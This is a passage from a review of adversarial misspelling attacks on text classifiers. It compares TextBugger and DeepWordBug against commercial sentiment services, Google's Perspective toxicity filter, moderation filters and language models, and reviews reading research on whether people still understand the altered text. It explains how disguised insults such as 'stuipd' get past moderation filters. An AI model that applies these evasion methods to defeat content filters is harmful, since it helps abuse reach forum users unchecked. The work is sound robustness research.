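| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 44.0 s | 4.6 s |
| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 0.14 s | 0.03 s |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 812.8 s | 129.0 s |
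| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% | 889.0 s | 134.0 s |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 674.2 s | 45.0 s |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% | 303.0 s | 59.4 s |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% | 585.7 s | 117.1 s |

Amazon's service changed its label after two or three edits on average. In one example, a disappointed Jodie Foster fan calls a film terrible and its script really weak, and the service labels the review negative with 100% confidence. Replacing characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" with look-alikes and adding a space in "weak" changes the label to positive, with 89% confidence. Google's service kept the correct label more often, but its accuracy under attack would still be only about 25%.

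Fooling the three systems that were least accurate on clean reviews (ParallelDots, Aylien and Amazon) took very few edits, between 1.2% and 2.2% of the words. A neutral category could contribute to both the low accuracy and the small number of edits. ParallelDots, for example, can label a review neutral, which is always wrong in a collection of only positive and negative reviews. As published, the algorithm counts any change of label as a success, so moving a negative review to neutral would be enough, and that is a much smaller change than moving it to positive.

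On the short Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, TextBugger's success rate ranged from 65.5% against fastText to 98.8% against IBM, and the attack changed only one or two words on average. For Microsoft's service, the paper gives the share of words changed as 7% in the text but 4.2% in the table. In a 32-word excerpt, 7% is about two words and 4.2% is just over one.

In tests on Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's sentiment analysis services, review length had little effect on TextBugger's success rate, but the attack changed Google's and IBM's confidence scores less on longer reviews. Even when the label did not change, the edits often moved the score towards the wrong label.

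### Texts that fool one system and not another

Li and colleagues also took texts that had fooled one of their three classifiers and tested them on the other two and on five of the outside systems. Success rates fell to between 14.5% and 31.4% on IMDB and between 16.5% and 39.5% on Rotten Tomatoes. The highest rate, 39.5%, came from texts prepared on the linear model and submitted to Microsoft.

DeepWordBug's texts transferred much better. One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues kept editing up to a fixed limit, while TextBugger stops as soon as one model changes its label. A text that has only just crossed one model's decision boundary may well not cross another's. Gao and colleagues' test was also easier, because they transferred texts only between versions of the same LSTM.

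Some of TextBugger's apparent transfer may be ordinary error. Amazon's service mislabelled 24.7% of the clean IMDB reviews and between 19.0% and 25.1% of the transferred ones. Unless Li and colleagues left out the reviews the service already mislabelled, these figures are hardly evidence of transfer. The result for Microsoft is more convincing, because its service mislabelled 10.4% of the clean reviews and between 24.8% and 31.4% of the transferred ones.

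An attack designed to transfer between models can do far better. Liu and colleagues used four classifiers at once to alter Yelp reviews, then submitted up to ten versions of each review to commercial services. At least one version succeeded for 75.3% of the reviews on Google Cloud and 64.1% on Alibaba Cloud. Their attack replaces words with synonyms, so the results do not show how well misspellings would transfer under the same method.

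### Is TextBugger better than DeepWordBug?

TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every system in both sets of reviews. Li and colleagues attribute this to the choice of edit, which DeepWordBug makes at random. But the attacks also differed in the kinds of edit they could use and in how many words they could change.

DeepWordBug always altered 10% of the words, or about 22 words in an IMDB review. That is more than TextBugger changed on average on any of the ten systems, so DeepWordBug's smaller number of successes was not simply due to a lack of edits. However, TextBugger could adjust the number of edits to the difficulty of the review, which DeepWordBug could not do. On Rotten Tomatoes, 10% is only about three words, whereas the limit of 30 edits that Gao and colleagues used would have covered nearly the whole excerpt. Li and colleagues therefore tested a much weaker version of the attack there.

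The difference in speed also needs more than one explanation. On IMDB, DeepWordBug took roughly 5 to 15 times as long as TextBugger, which is expected if TextBugger scores only a few sentences. But most Rotten Tomatoes excerpts are single sentences, so ranking sentences doesn't reduce the work, and DeepWordBug still took 2 to 12 times as long. Perhaps Li and colleagues used DeepWordBug's combined score, which takes about two queries per word.

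Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks more evenly by allowing each one 100 queries per text. They attacked BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextBugger succeeded more often against all three models, with 45.9% against BERT compared with 37.8% for DeepWordBug. It was also ahead on AG's News. On IMDB, DeepWordBug did better, with 16.5% against BERT and 29.6% against the LSTM, compared with 13.6% and 16.4% for TextBugger. TextBugger appears to lead on Yelp as well, but its three success rates there are the same as on Rotten Tomatoes in a different order, so they may be a copying error.

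The IMDB result is surprising, because ranking sentences first should help most when a review is long and queries are scarce. Scoring every word of an average review would exceed the query limit before the first edit. The version of TextBugger in this test may have scored words across the whole text, or trying five candidates for each word may have used up too many of the remaining queries. Whatever the cause, TextBugger is the stronger attack on short texts but not on long ones under a tight query limit.

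### BERT and today's services

With more queries, TextBugger still defeats BERT most of the time. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran it with three query limits for each kind of text and gave it the confidence values it needs. The table shows its success rates, with the query limit in brackets.

| Texts | Lowest limit | Middle limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 32.6% (50) | 58.9% (100) | 63.3% (150) |
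| AG's News | 23.9% (100) | 45.6% (200) | 56.8% (300) |
| Yelp | 38.4% (200) | 63.2% (400) | 76.4% (600) |
| IMDB | 44.8% (400) | 69.8% (700) | 76.1% (1,000) |

At the highest limit on IMDB, the attack changed 7.7% of the words, similar to the 6.9% against the LSTM in 2019. Li and colleagues' central finding that a few well-chosen edits can change the label of a long review therefore still holds for classifiers of this type. But 1,000 queries per review would be expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. Guo and colleagues also point out that most such services do not return the confidence values that TextBugger depends on.

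TextBugger's near-perfect results from 2019 do not reliably predict how well it works on a live service now. When Liu and colleagues ran it with 100 queries on 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Google Cloud and 56.5% on Alibaba Cloud. In 2019, it had succeeded against Google in 70.1% of cases on IMDB. The reviews and query limits differ, so the decline does not measure how much Google has improved its service. Google Cloud did badly against the synonym attack with ten queries, so its resistance to TextBugger does not extend to all small changes in wording.

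### Large language models as sentiment classifiers

Zhuo and colleagues found that large language models cope well with words split into single characters, so both attacks should be much less effective against them. The recent studies of these models support this only indirectly, because none of them uses TextBugger or DeepWordBug to misspell reviews for a large language model to classify.

Most recent attacks replace words with synonyms instead, partly because some definitions of a valid attack rule out misspellings. *Breaking BERT* (2025), for example, requires an altered text to remain fluent and counts a spelling error as a violation. Language models are still vulnerable under such rules. Belde and colleagues changed the label that Llama 3 gave to IMDB reviews in 98% of cases by replacing about 7% of the words, with an average of 430 queries per success. Guo and colleagues succeeded against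 a version of GPT-4o in 71.7% of cases on Rotten Tomatoes and 50.7% on Yelp, but had to replace about a fifth of the words.

Some of these successful attacks may have changed the sentiment of the text itself. When volunteers read Rotten Tomatoes excerpts that the same method had altered to fool BERT, they gave the original label in only 70.4% of cases, compared with 90.6% for IMDB reviews. A synonym can weaken or reverse the opinion in a short excerpt, and a model that then changes its answer isn't wrong. A misspelling is less likely to do this, so results for synonyms can't be assumed to hold for typos.

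Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, applied DeepWordBug to language models, but they misspelled the instruction rather than the reviews. One altered instruction read "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it" as positive or negative. They searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most, while leaving the label names intact. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7% of its original value across two models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, and three classification tasks, including sentiment. Replacing words in the instruction lowered it by 17.4%. These losses matter because a single bad instruction can affect every review, but someone who writes a review normally has no control over the instruction.

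Texts altered to fool a smaller model can also mislead a larger one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested this on a different task, judging which of two long answers people would prefer. DeepWordBug changed the judgement of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, in 25% of cases, compared with 15.6% for a synonym attack. When GPT-4o judged the texts DeepWordBug had altered, its scores fell by about a tenth. The edits were tailored to ModernBERT, so an attack that could query GPT-4o directly might lower its scores further.

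*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) concludes from attacks on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that minor changes do not easily mislead modern language models. Zhao and colleagues found much the same for ordinary typos in classification. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models scored almost the same with one typo for every ten words as on clean text. Even with seven typos for every ten words, the OLMo models, which had trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 percentage points across several languages. The same rate of typos lowered Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 40% to 27%. Sentiment analysis is probably closer to XNLI than to mathematics, because a review usually expresses its opinion more than once, while a single misread word can make a mathematics problem unsolvable.

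## Misspelling and toxic comment detection

People who use a translator or review a film normally want the software to interpret their text correctly. Someone posting an abusive comment often doesn't, because a filter that recognises the insult may hide the comment, while readers can still make out a misspelled word. The insult may also be a single word, unlike the opinion in a film review. Without "stupid", the sentence "It's stupid and wrong" contains little that a classifier could identify as toxic. Filter operators therefore have to expect deliberate misspellings from ordinary users, and a few of these can remove most of the evidence that a comment is toxic.

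### Perspective in 2017

The developers of Perspective, Google's toxicity detection service, defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Soon after Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine sample phrases from the service's demonstration page and altered the offensive words by doubling or swapping letters or adding dots or spaces. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. The score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when "stupid" was changed to "stuipd".

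Adding "not" to reverse the meaning had much less effect. The nine phrases, including one saying that Trump voters are not morons, still scored between 65% and 84%. The model apparently reacted more to certain words than to a sentence's meaning, which would explain both failures.

Hosseini and colleagues tested only nine phrases and tried edits on each one until its score dropped, so their results can't be used to estimate a success rate. They report that the service was somewhat robust when they misspelled toxic words at random. Their most practical finding is that an edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others. They suggest temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, which would make it harder to search for a working misspelling but would not stop someone who already knew one.

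### TextBugger on Wikipedia comments

The Wikipedia comments that Li and colleagues used come from a public competition on the data science platform Kaggle. Raters had given them six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Li and colleagues merged these into one, so a successful attack on a threat counts the same as one on a swear word. They balanced the toxic and non-toxic classes and kept only comments of up to 200 words, because some services limited the input length. The comments average 55 words. They also removed texts with many repeated characters as abnormal, although stretching a word is a common way to disguise it. The test set may therefore contain fewer deliberate misspellings than the original comments.

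With white-box access, TextBugger succeeded in 92.3% of cases against a logistic regression, 82.5% against a CNN and 94.8% against an LSTM. It changed about a tenth of the words, or five to six per comment. Random edits to 10% of the words succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases. The LSTM was the easiest model to fool here, whereas the linear model was the easiest in sentiment analysis, so linear models do not seem to be more vulnerable in general.

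Three of the five targets in the black-box tests were ready-made toxicity services. Li and colleagues trained the other two, the IBM and Facebook classifiers, on 80% of the Kaggle data, without knowing how the models worked internally.

| System | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
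| IBM Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

TextBugger changed about three words in an average comment when attacking Perspective. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words, or five to six, and succeeded slightly more than half as often.

The 32% reported for Aylien would mean about 18 changed words per comment. It may be a misprint for 3.2%, because DeepWordBug fooled the same service more than half the time by altering only 10% of the words, without choosing edits for their effect. Changing a third of the words would also make it hard to stay above TextBugger's similarity limit. If the figure is correct, the attack on Aylien hardly counts as a small change.

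The black-box success rates are lower than for sentiment analysis, where TextBugger's never fell below 65%. This is surprising if a comment's toxicity depends on so few words. One possible reason is that a comment with several insults remains toxic until the attacker has disguised all of them. The classifiers may also have learned some misspelled insults from their training data, since abusive authors were already misspelling them.

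Perspective's clean accuracy of 98.7% probably overstates how well it worked elsewhere. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, also supplied much of the field's data. A high score on such data shows that Perspective reproduces this scheme's labels, but not that it would agree with a particular forum's moderators.

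Perspective's high accuracy on clean comments makes it a good test of transfer. When Li and colleagues submitted texts that had fooled their own three classifiers, Perspective mislabelled between 23.1% and 38.1% of them, compared with 1.3% of the clean comments, so most of these errors must come from the edits. ParallelDots mislabelled between 28.1% and 54.3%, but its error rate on clean comments was already close to 28.1%.

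### Thresholds and balanced data

Perspective returns a toxicity score without a label. Li and colleagues treated a score of 22% as 78% non-toxic, which in effect sets the threshold at 50%, so the 60.1% success rate applies only to that threshold. In one of their examples, three edits lower a comment's score from 92% to 22%, which would get it past almost any filter. But TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes, so other successful texts may have ended just below 50%. A site that flagged everything above 40% would still catch those, while one that flagged only scores above 70% would take fewer edits to evade.

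The score is also hard to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised it on data with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the comments with that score on a real site are toxic. Researchers set their own threshold for each study, such as 70%, and often did not report it. Some sites don't use the score to delete comments. The *New York Times*, for example, planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators, who might still see a comment whose score had dropped from 92% to 45%.

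The toxic and harmless classes are equal in size, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether they attacked both. Their success rates may therefore include harmless comments that were made to look toxic, although a troll only wants toxic comments to pass as harmless. If half the attacked comments were harmless, a 60.1% success rate would require at least 20% of them to be classified as toxic, even if every toxic comment got through. Misspelling a harmless comment rarely creates an insult, so most of the attacked comments were probably toxic. Li and colleagues also report that scores shifted towards non-toxic overall.

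Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 comments on a forum are toxic, and that the filter mislabels 1.3% of each class. It catches 49 toxic comments and wrongly flags 12 harmless ones. If every abusive commenter then used TextBugger and succeeded 60.1% of the time, the filter would catch only about 20 of the 50, and more than a third of the comments it flagged would be harmless. Its accuracy over all comments would fall from 98.7% to 95.7%, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the filter was missing most of the abuse. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the same attack would lower accuracy to 69%.

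### Misspellings from real comments

TextBugger's edits come from rules that researchers invented. Le, Lee and colleagues (*Perturbations in the Wild*, 2022) instead collected over 600,000 misspellings and other variants that people had written. They searched 18.3 million texts, including tweets, comments and search queries, mostly from collections likely to contain abuse.

An adapted version of Soundex, a method for indexing surnames by sound, finds variants of the same word. Soundex keeps a word's first letter and turns the consonants after it into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The adapted version also recognises look-alike characters and can keep more than the first letter. It counts two spellings as variants if they have the same code and a small edit distance, as "republican" and "republikan" do. The method finds some spellings that fixed rules miss, such as words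 with stretched vowels or capitals that add a second meaning, but it can also group unrelated words that sound alike.

Le and colleagues then checked how many misspellings of offensive words from each source occur in real comments:

| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| Human-written collection | 82.4% | 55.7% |

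The two columns are not directly comparable. The Reddit test used five very common offensive words and included only spellings used by at least 50 people. The news test involved searching 34 million comments for misspellings of over 3,000 offensive words.

The percentages also make TextBugger look less realistic than it is, because it produces many spellings that people use among a much larger number that they don't. It generated about 152,000 misspellings for the news test, of which some 11,000 occurred in real comments. The human-written collection supplied only 29,000, of which 16,000 occurred in real comments. DeepWordBug's result is probably weak evidence about the original attack, because Le and colleagues describe a version that uses look-alike characters.

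Almost half of the human-written misspellings did not appear in the 34 million news comments. A fixed list of misspellings would therefore miss many new ones, even if it were compiled from millions of real posts.

Human-written misspellings are about as harmful as invented ones when an attacker chooses among them. Le and colleagues searched for the most damaging spelling of each important word and tried only to make toxic texts look harmless. On a set of toxic comments, they fooled BERT 72% of the time, compared with 76% for TextBugger. Against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, they succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 77% for TextBugger. They attribute the better result to capital letters, which their version of BERT ignores but this version of RoBERTa distinguishes.

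The same study shows how much the choice of words to misspell matters for Perspective. On 200 toxic comments, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when random human-written misspellings affected a quarter of each sentence, and to 0.82 when they affected half. It fell to 0.12 when the attack chose among human-written and TextBugger edits. These scores are probably the share of comments that Perspective caught. Le and colleagues call them precision, the share of flagged comments that are really toxic, but that would always be 1 on a set with only toxic comments. Perspective's score on real abuse presumably lies between the random and targeted results, since people tend to disguise the insult rather than random words, but few search systematically for the best spelling.

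In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) test a more moderate case, with one misspelling per comment. They used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each comment and replaced it with a human-written variant. Crowd workers checked the 2,120 altered comments, and 1,339 remained. Ye and colleagues report that such misspellings still mislead BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective. But they had first removed comments with other non-standard words, so the test does not reproduce the mixture of slang, typos and disguised insults in a real thread.

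### Perspective's new model

In 2022 Jigsaw described a new model for Perspective that has no fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, give misspelling as one reason for the change, along with emojis and other disguises. The model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position $i$, it considers blocks of one to four bytes and combines their vectors $X_{b,i}$ into one:

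$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\, X_{b,i}$$

The model learns how to set the weights $P_{b,i}$, which add up to 1, so it can give more weight to short blocks in one place and long blocks in another instead of always splitting a word into the same fragments. A transformer then processes the shortened sequence.

Lees and colleagues report that the model matched or outperformed the others they tested on deliberately disguised comments. Earlier research had found that character-based models could be more vulnerable to misspelling than word-based ones, so using smaller units probably doesn't fully explain the result. The new model was also trained on about 4.6 billion messages and comments, many of them from online forums, which would have included many real misspellings. On English comments from the live service, it scored slightly lower than a customised BERT (0.977 compared with 0.982),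 and its main advantage was in other languages.

Some of the old attacks had stopped working by 2022. When Ye and colleagues resubmitted four published examples, the altered texts scored between 0.55 and 0.88, compared with 0.07 to 0.27 in the original studies. The 2017 phrase with "idiiot" rose from 0.20 to 0.88. These scores show that Jigsaw had fixed known weaknesses, but the developers could have trained the model on exactly these texts. Le and colleagues published a much worse result in March 2022, but they may have tested the older model, since Jigsaw's paper on the new one had appeared only a month earlier. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) concludes that the service has not improved significantly since the 2017 study, but its experiments tested negation, not misspelling.

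These results are hard to put in order because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A misspelled text's score can therefore change because of a general shift in scoring as well as better handling of typos.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

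Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, which its team attributes partly to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare new classifiers with these scores, but after the closure they will not be able to test how Perspective scores a new misspelling.

One of the few recent tests of random noise on moderation systems comes from the developers of a filter for the Singapore government. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, copied each text in a set of Singlish messages five times and inserted random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. Singlish is a Singaporean form of English that mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. They measured performance with

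$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. The table gives $F_1$ as a percentage.

| Filter | Clean | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 52.2 |

Random noise lowered the score of OpenAI's widely available filter by almost a fifth, while LionGuard 2, a small classifier trained mainly on local comments, lost very little. LionGuard 2 uses text vectors from an OpenAI model, so vectors from a general-purpose model can evidently preserve enough of a misspelled message to classify it. The older LionGuard's improvement is a reason for caution, because noise may have made it flag more texts of every kind. That would raise recall, and $F_1$ alone does not show how many of those texts were harmless. The OpenAI filter's loss might also be smaller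 on standard English, and the test does not show how any of the three would respond to misspellings chosen to defeat them.

Some forum operators also use general language models to sort posts by their own community's rules, according to one participant in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse. Such models probably handle random misspellings better than the classifiers of 2019, since Zhuo and colleagues found that language models tolerate heavy character noise in other tasks. But an abusive author can keep trying until a post gets through, and a model may recognise a misspelled word and still misjudge the comment. Hartmann and colleagues note that with open models such as Llama Guard, the operator writes the definition of harmful content into the instructions. A robustness figure measured on one site may therefore not hold on another that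 uses the same model with different rules.

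## Whether readers still understand the altered text

All four studies assume that people would still read the altered texts correctly. Heigold et al. and Belinkov and Bisk cite reading research in support, but the best measurements come from milder changes than some in their tests.

### The "Cambridge University" text

Belinkov and Bisk gave their translation systems an internet text that circulated in September 2003. It claims that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of a word's letters does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of nobody in the city doing such research.

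The claim that readers can understand words with scrambled middle letters seems to go back to Rawlinson's 1976 University of Nottingham thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. It describes 16 experiments with adults and children, or about 36 counting variants. One condition kept the first two and last two letters of each word in place and randomized the order of the rest. Another replaced the middle letters with x's. Comparing the two shows whether misplaced letters still help a reader. Rawlinson concluded that people identify middle letters largely independently of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he recalled that scrambling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page. He never managed to publish the main findings in a journal, and his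 later summary of the thesis contains conclusions but no measurements.

The internet text is also unusually easy to read. Davis points out that in one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words are unchanged, mostly short grammatical words that show how the sentence fits together. Many of the changes only swap neighbouring letters or keep the word's sound, and none produces a different real word. Davis scrambled news reports by the same rule, and "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient) is much harder to read. Some scrambled sentences have more than one solution. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

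*The 'Cambridge email'*, a later page on the same text from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, explains this with a model in which readers gather just enough evidence to tell which word they are looking at. A reader who has made out the letters of "read" but is unsure of the order of the middle two can stop there, because "raed" is not a word, but needs the order to tell "salt" from "slat".

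### How much a moved letter slows readers

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students at the University of Durham as they read 80 sentences. The researchers swapped neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, or about 40% of all words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
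|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inner | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| Last | problme | 189 | 26% |
| First | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The often-cited slowdown of 11% therefore applies only to inner letters, and the slowdown is more than three times as large when the first letters move. (The accepted manuscript gives 12%, which matches the increase in reading time rather than the loss of speed.) Rayner and colleagues expect jumbled text to slow readers more than they measured, because they left the other words intact. The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half of them said they had failed to understand a few words. *Eye movements when reading transposed text* (White, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), a fuller study by the same group, again found first letters to be the most important.

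Swaps seem to affect understanding much less than reading speed. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, gave similar sentences to 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. On average, they answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and accuracy did not differ significantly between normal text and text with swaps in any position. They then saw the sentences again and circled the words they did not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled no swapped words, and nobody circled more than two. The instructions had warned them about mixed-up letters, which may have helped.

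The same readers circled an average of nine out of ten random letter strings. The example Warrington and colleagues print, "eoynam", happens to be an anagram of "yeoman", so at least one of these strings resembles a full scramble.

Belinkov and Bisk cite the 11% as the slowdown for noisy text in general and write that there appears to be no evidence that the first and last letters have to stay in place for comprehension. For a single swap of neighbouring letters, the later results support them on comprehension but not on speed. But their full scramble, which turns "noise" into "iones", changes words much more, and they did not test whether people can read whole sentences of such words. The systems' BLEU scores of less than 2 on fully scrambled text are therefore weak evidence of a gap between models and readers.

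Replacing letters impairs reading far more than moving them. In a 1975 experiment summarised by Rayner and colleagues, reading time doubled when inner letters were replaced with similar-looking ones ("pncblem"). It tripled when the inner replacements looked different ("prkylem") and quadrupled when such replacements came at the start of a word ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the replacements were inner letters of similar shape. These examples replace two letters of a seven-letter word, so one flip or keyboard slip should do less harm. Replacement also appears to be worse than reordering for models, since Heigold and colleagues' translation systems lost more quality from flips than from swaps at the same rate. Part of that extra loss may occur because flips remove information that neither people nor models could easily recover.

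### Readers in the four studies

Heigold and colleagues did not test readers. Belinkov and Bisk tested one, a native speaker who translated the German version of the internet sentence and did not already know it. However, 10 of the sentence's 32 words are unchanged and the others keep their first and last letters, so the result does not show that readers can understand the full scramble or keyboard slips. There is some indirect evidence that readers can understand natural noise, because somebody recognised and corrected each recorded error in its original sentence. But Belinkov and Bisk inserted these errors into different sentences, many at a time, so the context may help readers less.

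Gao and colleagues give examples of altered text and judge that people can still read them. DeepWordBug's 30 edits alter at most 40% of the words in an average Enron email, Yelp review or Amazon review, which is within the range that Rayner and colleagues tested. In AG's News, the edits alter about three quarters of the words, well beyond that range. The main attack also replaces letters instead of swapping them, so the favourable results for swaps do not directly apply to it.

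Only Li and colleagues ran a proper study with readers. They used 500 original and 500 altered texts from IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the texts and marked any suspicious words. The study collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers, who correctly labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Nearly all the mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts. With 500 texts in each group, chance could easily explain the difference of 0.6 percentage points, and a true difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

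The edits thus preserved the label, but this does not show that people understood every word. Someone who skips ten misspelled words in a 216-word review will usually still know whether the reviewer liked the film. For classification, that is enough to count the model's answer as an error. It also suggests that the rest of the review contained plenty of evidence for the right label, which the classifier failed to use.

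Short texts are a harder case. The published percentages combine reviews and comments, so the loss could be larger than they show for comments whose toxicity depends on one word. The study also left out the short Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, on which Guo and colleagues' synonym attack often changed the readers' answers as well.

The workers noticed 30.1% of the inserted errors, from which Li and colleagues conclude that the edits are inconspicuous. But they noticed only 38.0% of the errors that the texts already contained, so some of them may not have looked very carefully. A reader also needs to notice just one error to see that something is odd. If each of ten errors had an independent 30.1% chance of catching the reader's eye, the chance of noticing at least one would be

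$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

With three errors, about as many as TextBugger introduced into an average comment to fool Perspective, a reader would have a 66% chance of noticing at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because a careless reader who misses one error will often miss the others too. About a third of the errors in the sample were there before the attack, so a reader who notices a typo cannot conclude that somebody has tampered with the text.

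Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to find, followed by look-alike characters, mostly zeros in place of the letter o. Whole-word replacements were the hardest, presumably because the new word is correctly spelled. They are also probably the most likely of TextBugger's five edits to change the meaning, so readers may misunderstand the text without noticing the edit.

### What similarity scores miss

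An attack may try thousands of altered texts, too many for people to check, so researchers rely on automatic limits such as edit distance. Edit distance does not measure meaning, so the swap that turns "on" into "no" counts the same as a harmless one. Warrington and colleagues left out swaps that produce real words, so their high comprehension scores do not cover this case. Heigold and colleagues believe that readers can usually correct "no" to "on" from the context. This is plausible for "a meal no the mneu" but would not hold in every sentence.

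Li and colleagues also report the Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words $A$ and $B$ in two texts:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one word changes in a sentence of ten different words, the two versions share 9 of the 11 distinct words they contain between them, so the score is 0.82. The score is the same whether the new word is an obvious typo or the opposite of the old one.

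Li and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot guarantee the same meaning. Their similarity limit of 0.8 therefore relies on vectors from a neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder. Almost 90% of the IMDB reviews they altered in the white-box attacks scored at least 0.9. A simplified encoder shows how such a high score can hide the loss of an important word. Suppose it adds up one vector per word, and all of these vectors have the same length and stand at right angles to each other. If $k$ out of $n$ words change into unrelated ones, the cosine between the two texts is

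$$\frac{n-k}{n}$$

If the encoder treated every word alike, a minimum similarity of 0.8 would allow 43 changed words in an average IMDB review and six in a Rotten Tomatoes excerpt, and losing "not" would count the same as losing "the". The real encoder does not treat words alike, but longer texts still seem to allow more changes. In TextBugger's attacks on the IBM and Microsoft services, more words were altered in longer reviews, yet the similarity did not fall.

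The encoder can presumably also fail on a typo that people understand at once, causing the attack to discard a readable text. Having crowd workers check the texts, as in Ye and colleagues' study of misspelled comments, can avoid this.

Changed numbers are a problem even for human checkers. In Heigold and colleagues' scrambled sentence, 10.74 again becomes 1.074, and the total on the receipt changes from 8.95 to 89.5. Nothing in the sentence shows that 89.5 is wrong, so a careful human translator would copy it. BLEU penalizes a system that does the same, because the reference has the original amount. Zhao and colleagues' more recent test avoids this problem by leaving all numbers unchanged.

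### How much damage an attack may do

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, object that DeepWordBug relies mainly on misspellings, and that too many of them may irreversibly change a text's meaning. They train their attack, which mixes misspellings with paraphrases, to keep the meaning and wording close to the original. But paraphrases carry a similar risk. In one of their examples, "movie was good" becomes "film is gud", which changes the tense as well as the spelling.

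The objection is strongest for short texts with many edits, such as the items in AG's News. It is weaker for TextBugger's long reviews, where the workers' labels hardly changed. Experiments are needed to find out how many misspellings a text can contain before people stop understanding it, and the reading studies cover only swaps in about 40% of the words.

One defence of misspelling attacks is that an attacker only needs people to get the message. Someone who posts an insult may not care that it takes a third longer to read or that everyone notices the odd spelling. Similarly, a spammer only needs the recipient to understand the offer. *Breaking BERT* requires a valid attack to contain no spelling errors, which would exclude the disguised insults that Le and colleagues found in real comments. For a filter operator, readability is therefore a more useful test than fluency.

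Translation needs a stricter test of comprehension than classification does, because every word of the source can matter. A reader who cannot make out "magltheuansr" may still gather that the news is bad and label the sentence negative, but cannot translate it without knowing that the word is "manslaughter".

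## Training on noisy text

All four studies also tested a remedy, which was to train the models on misspelled text. Researchers take the usual training pairs, misspell the source text by some rule, and keep the correct translation or label. If $q$ is the share of sentences they leave clean, training minimises the average over all pairs of

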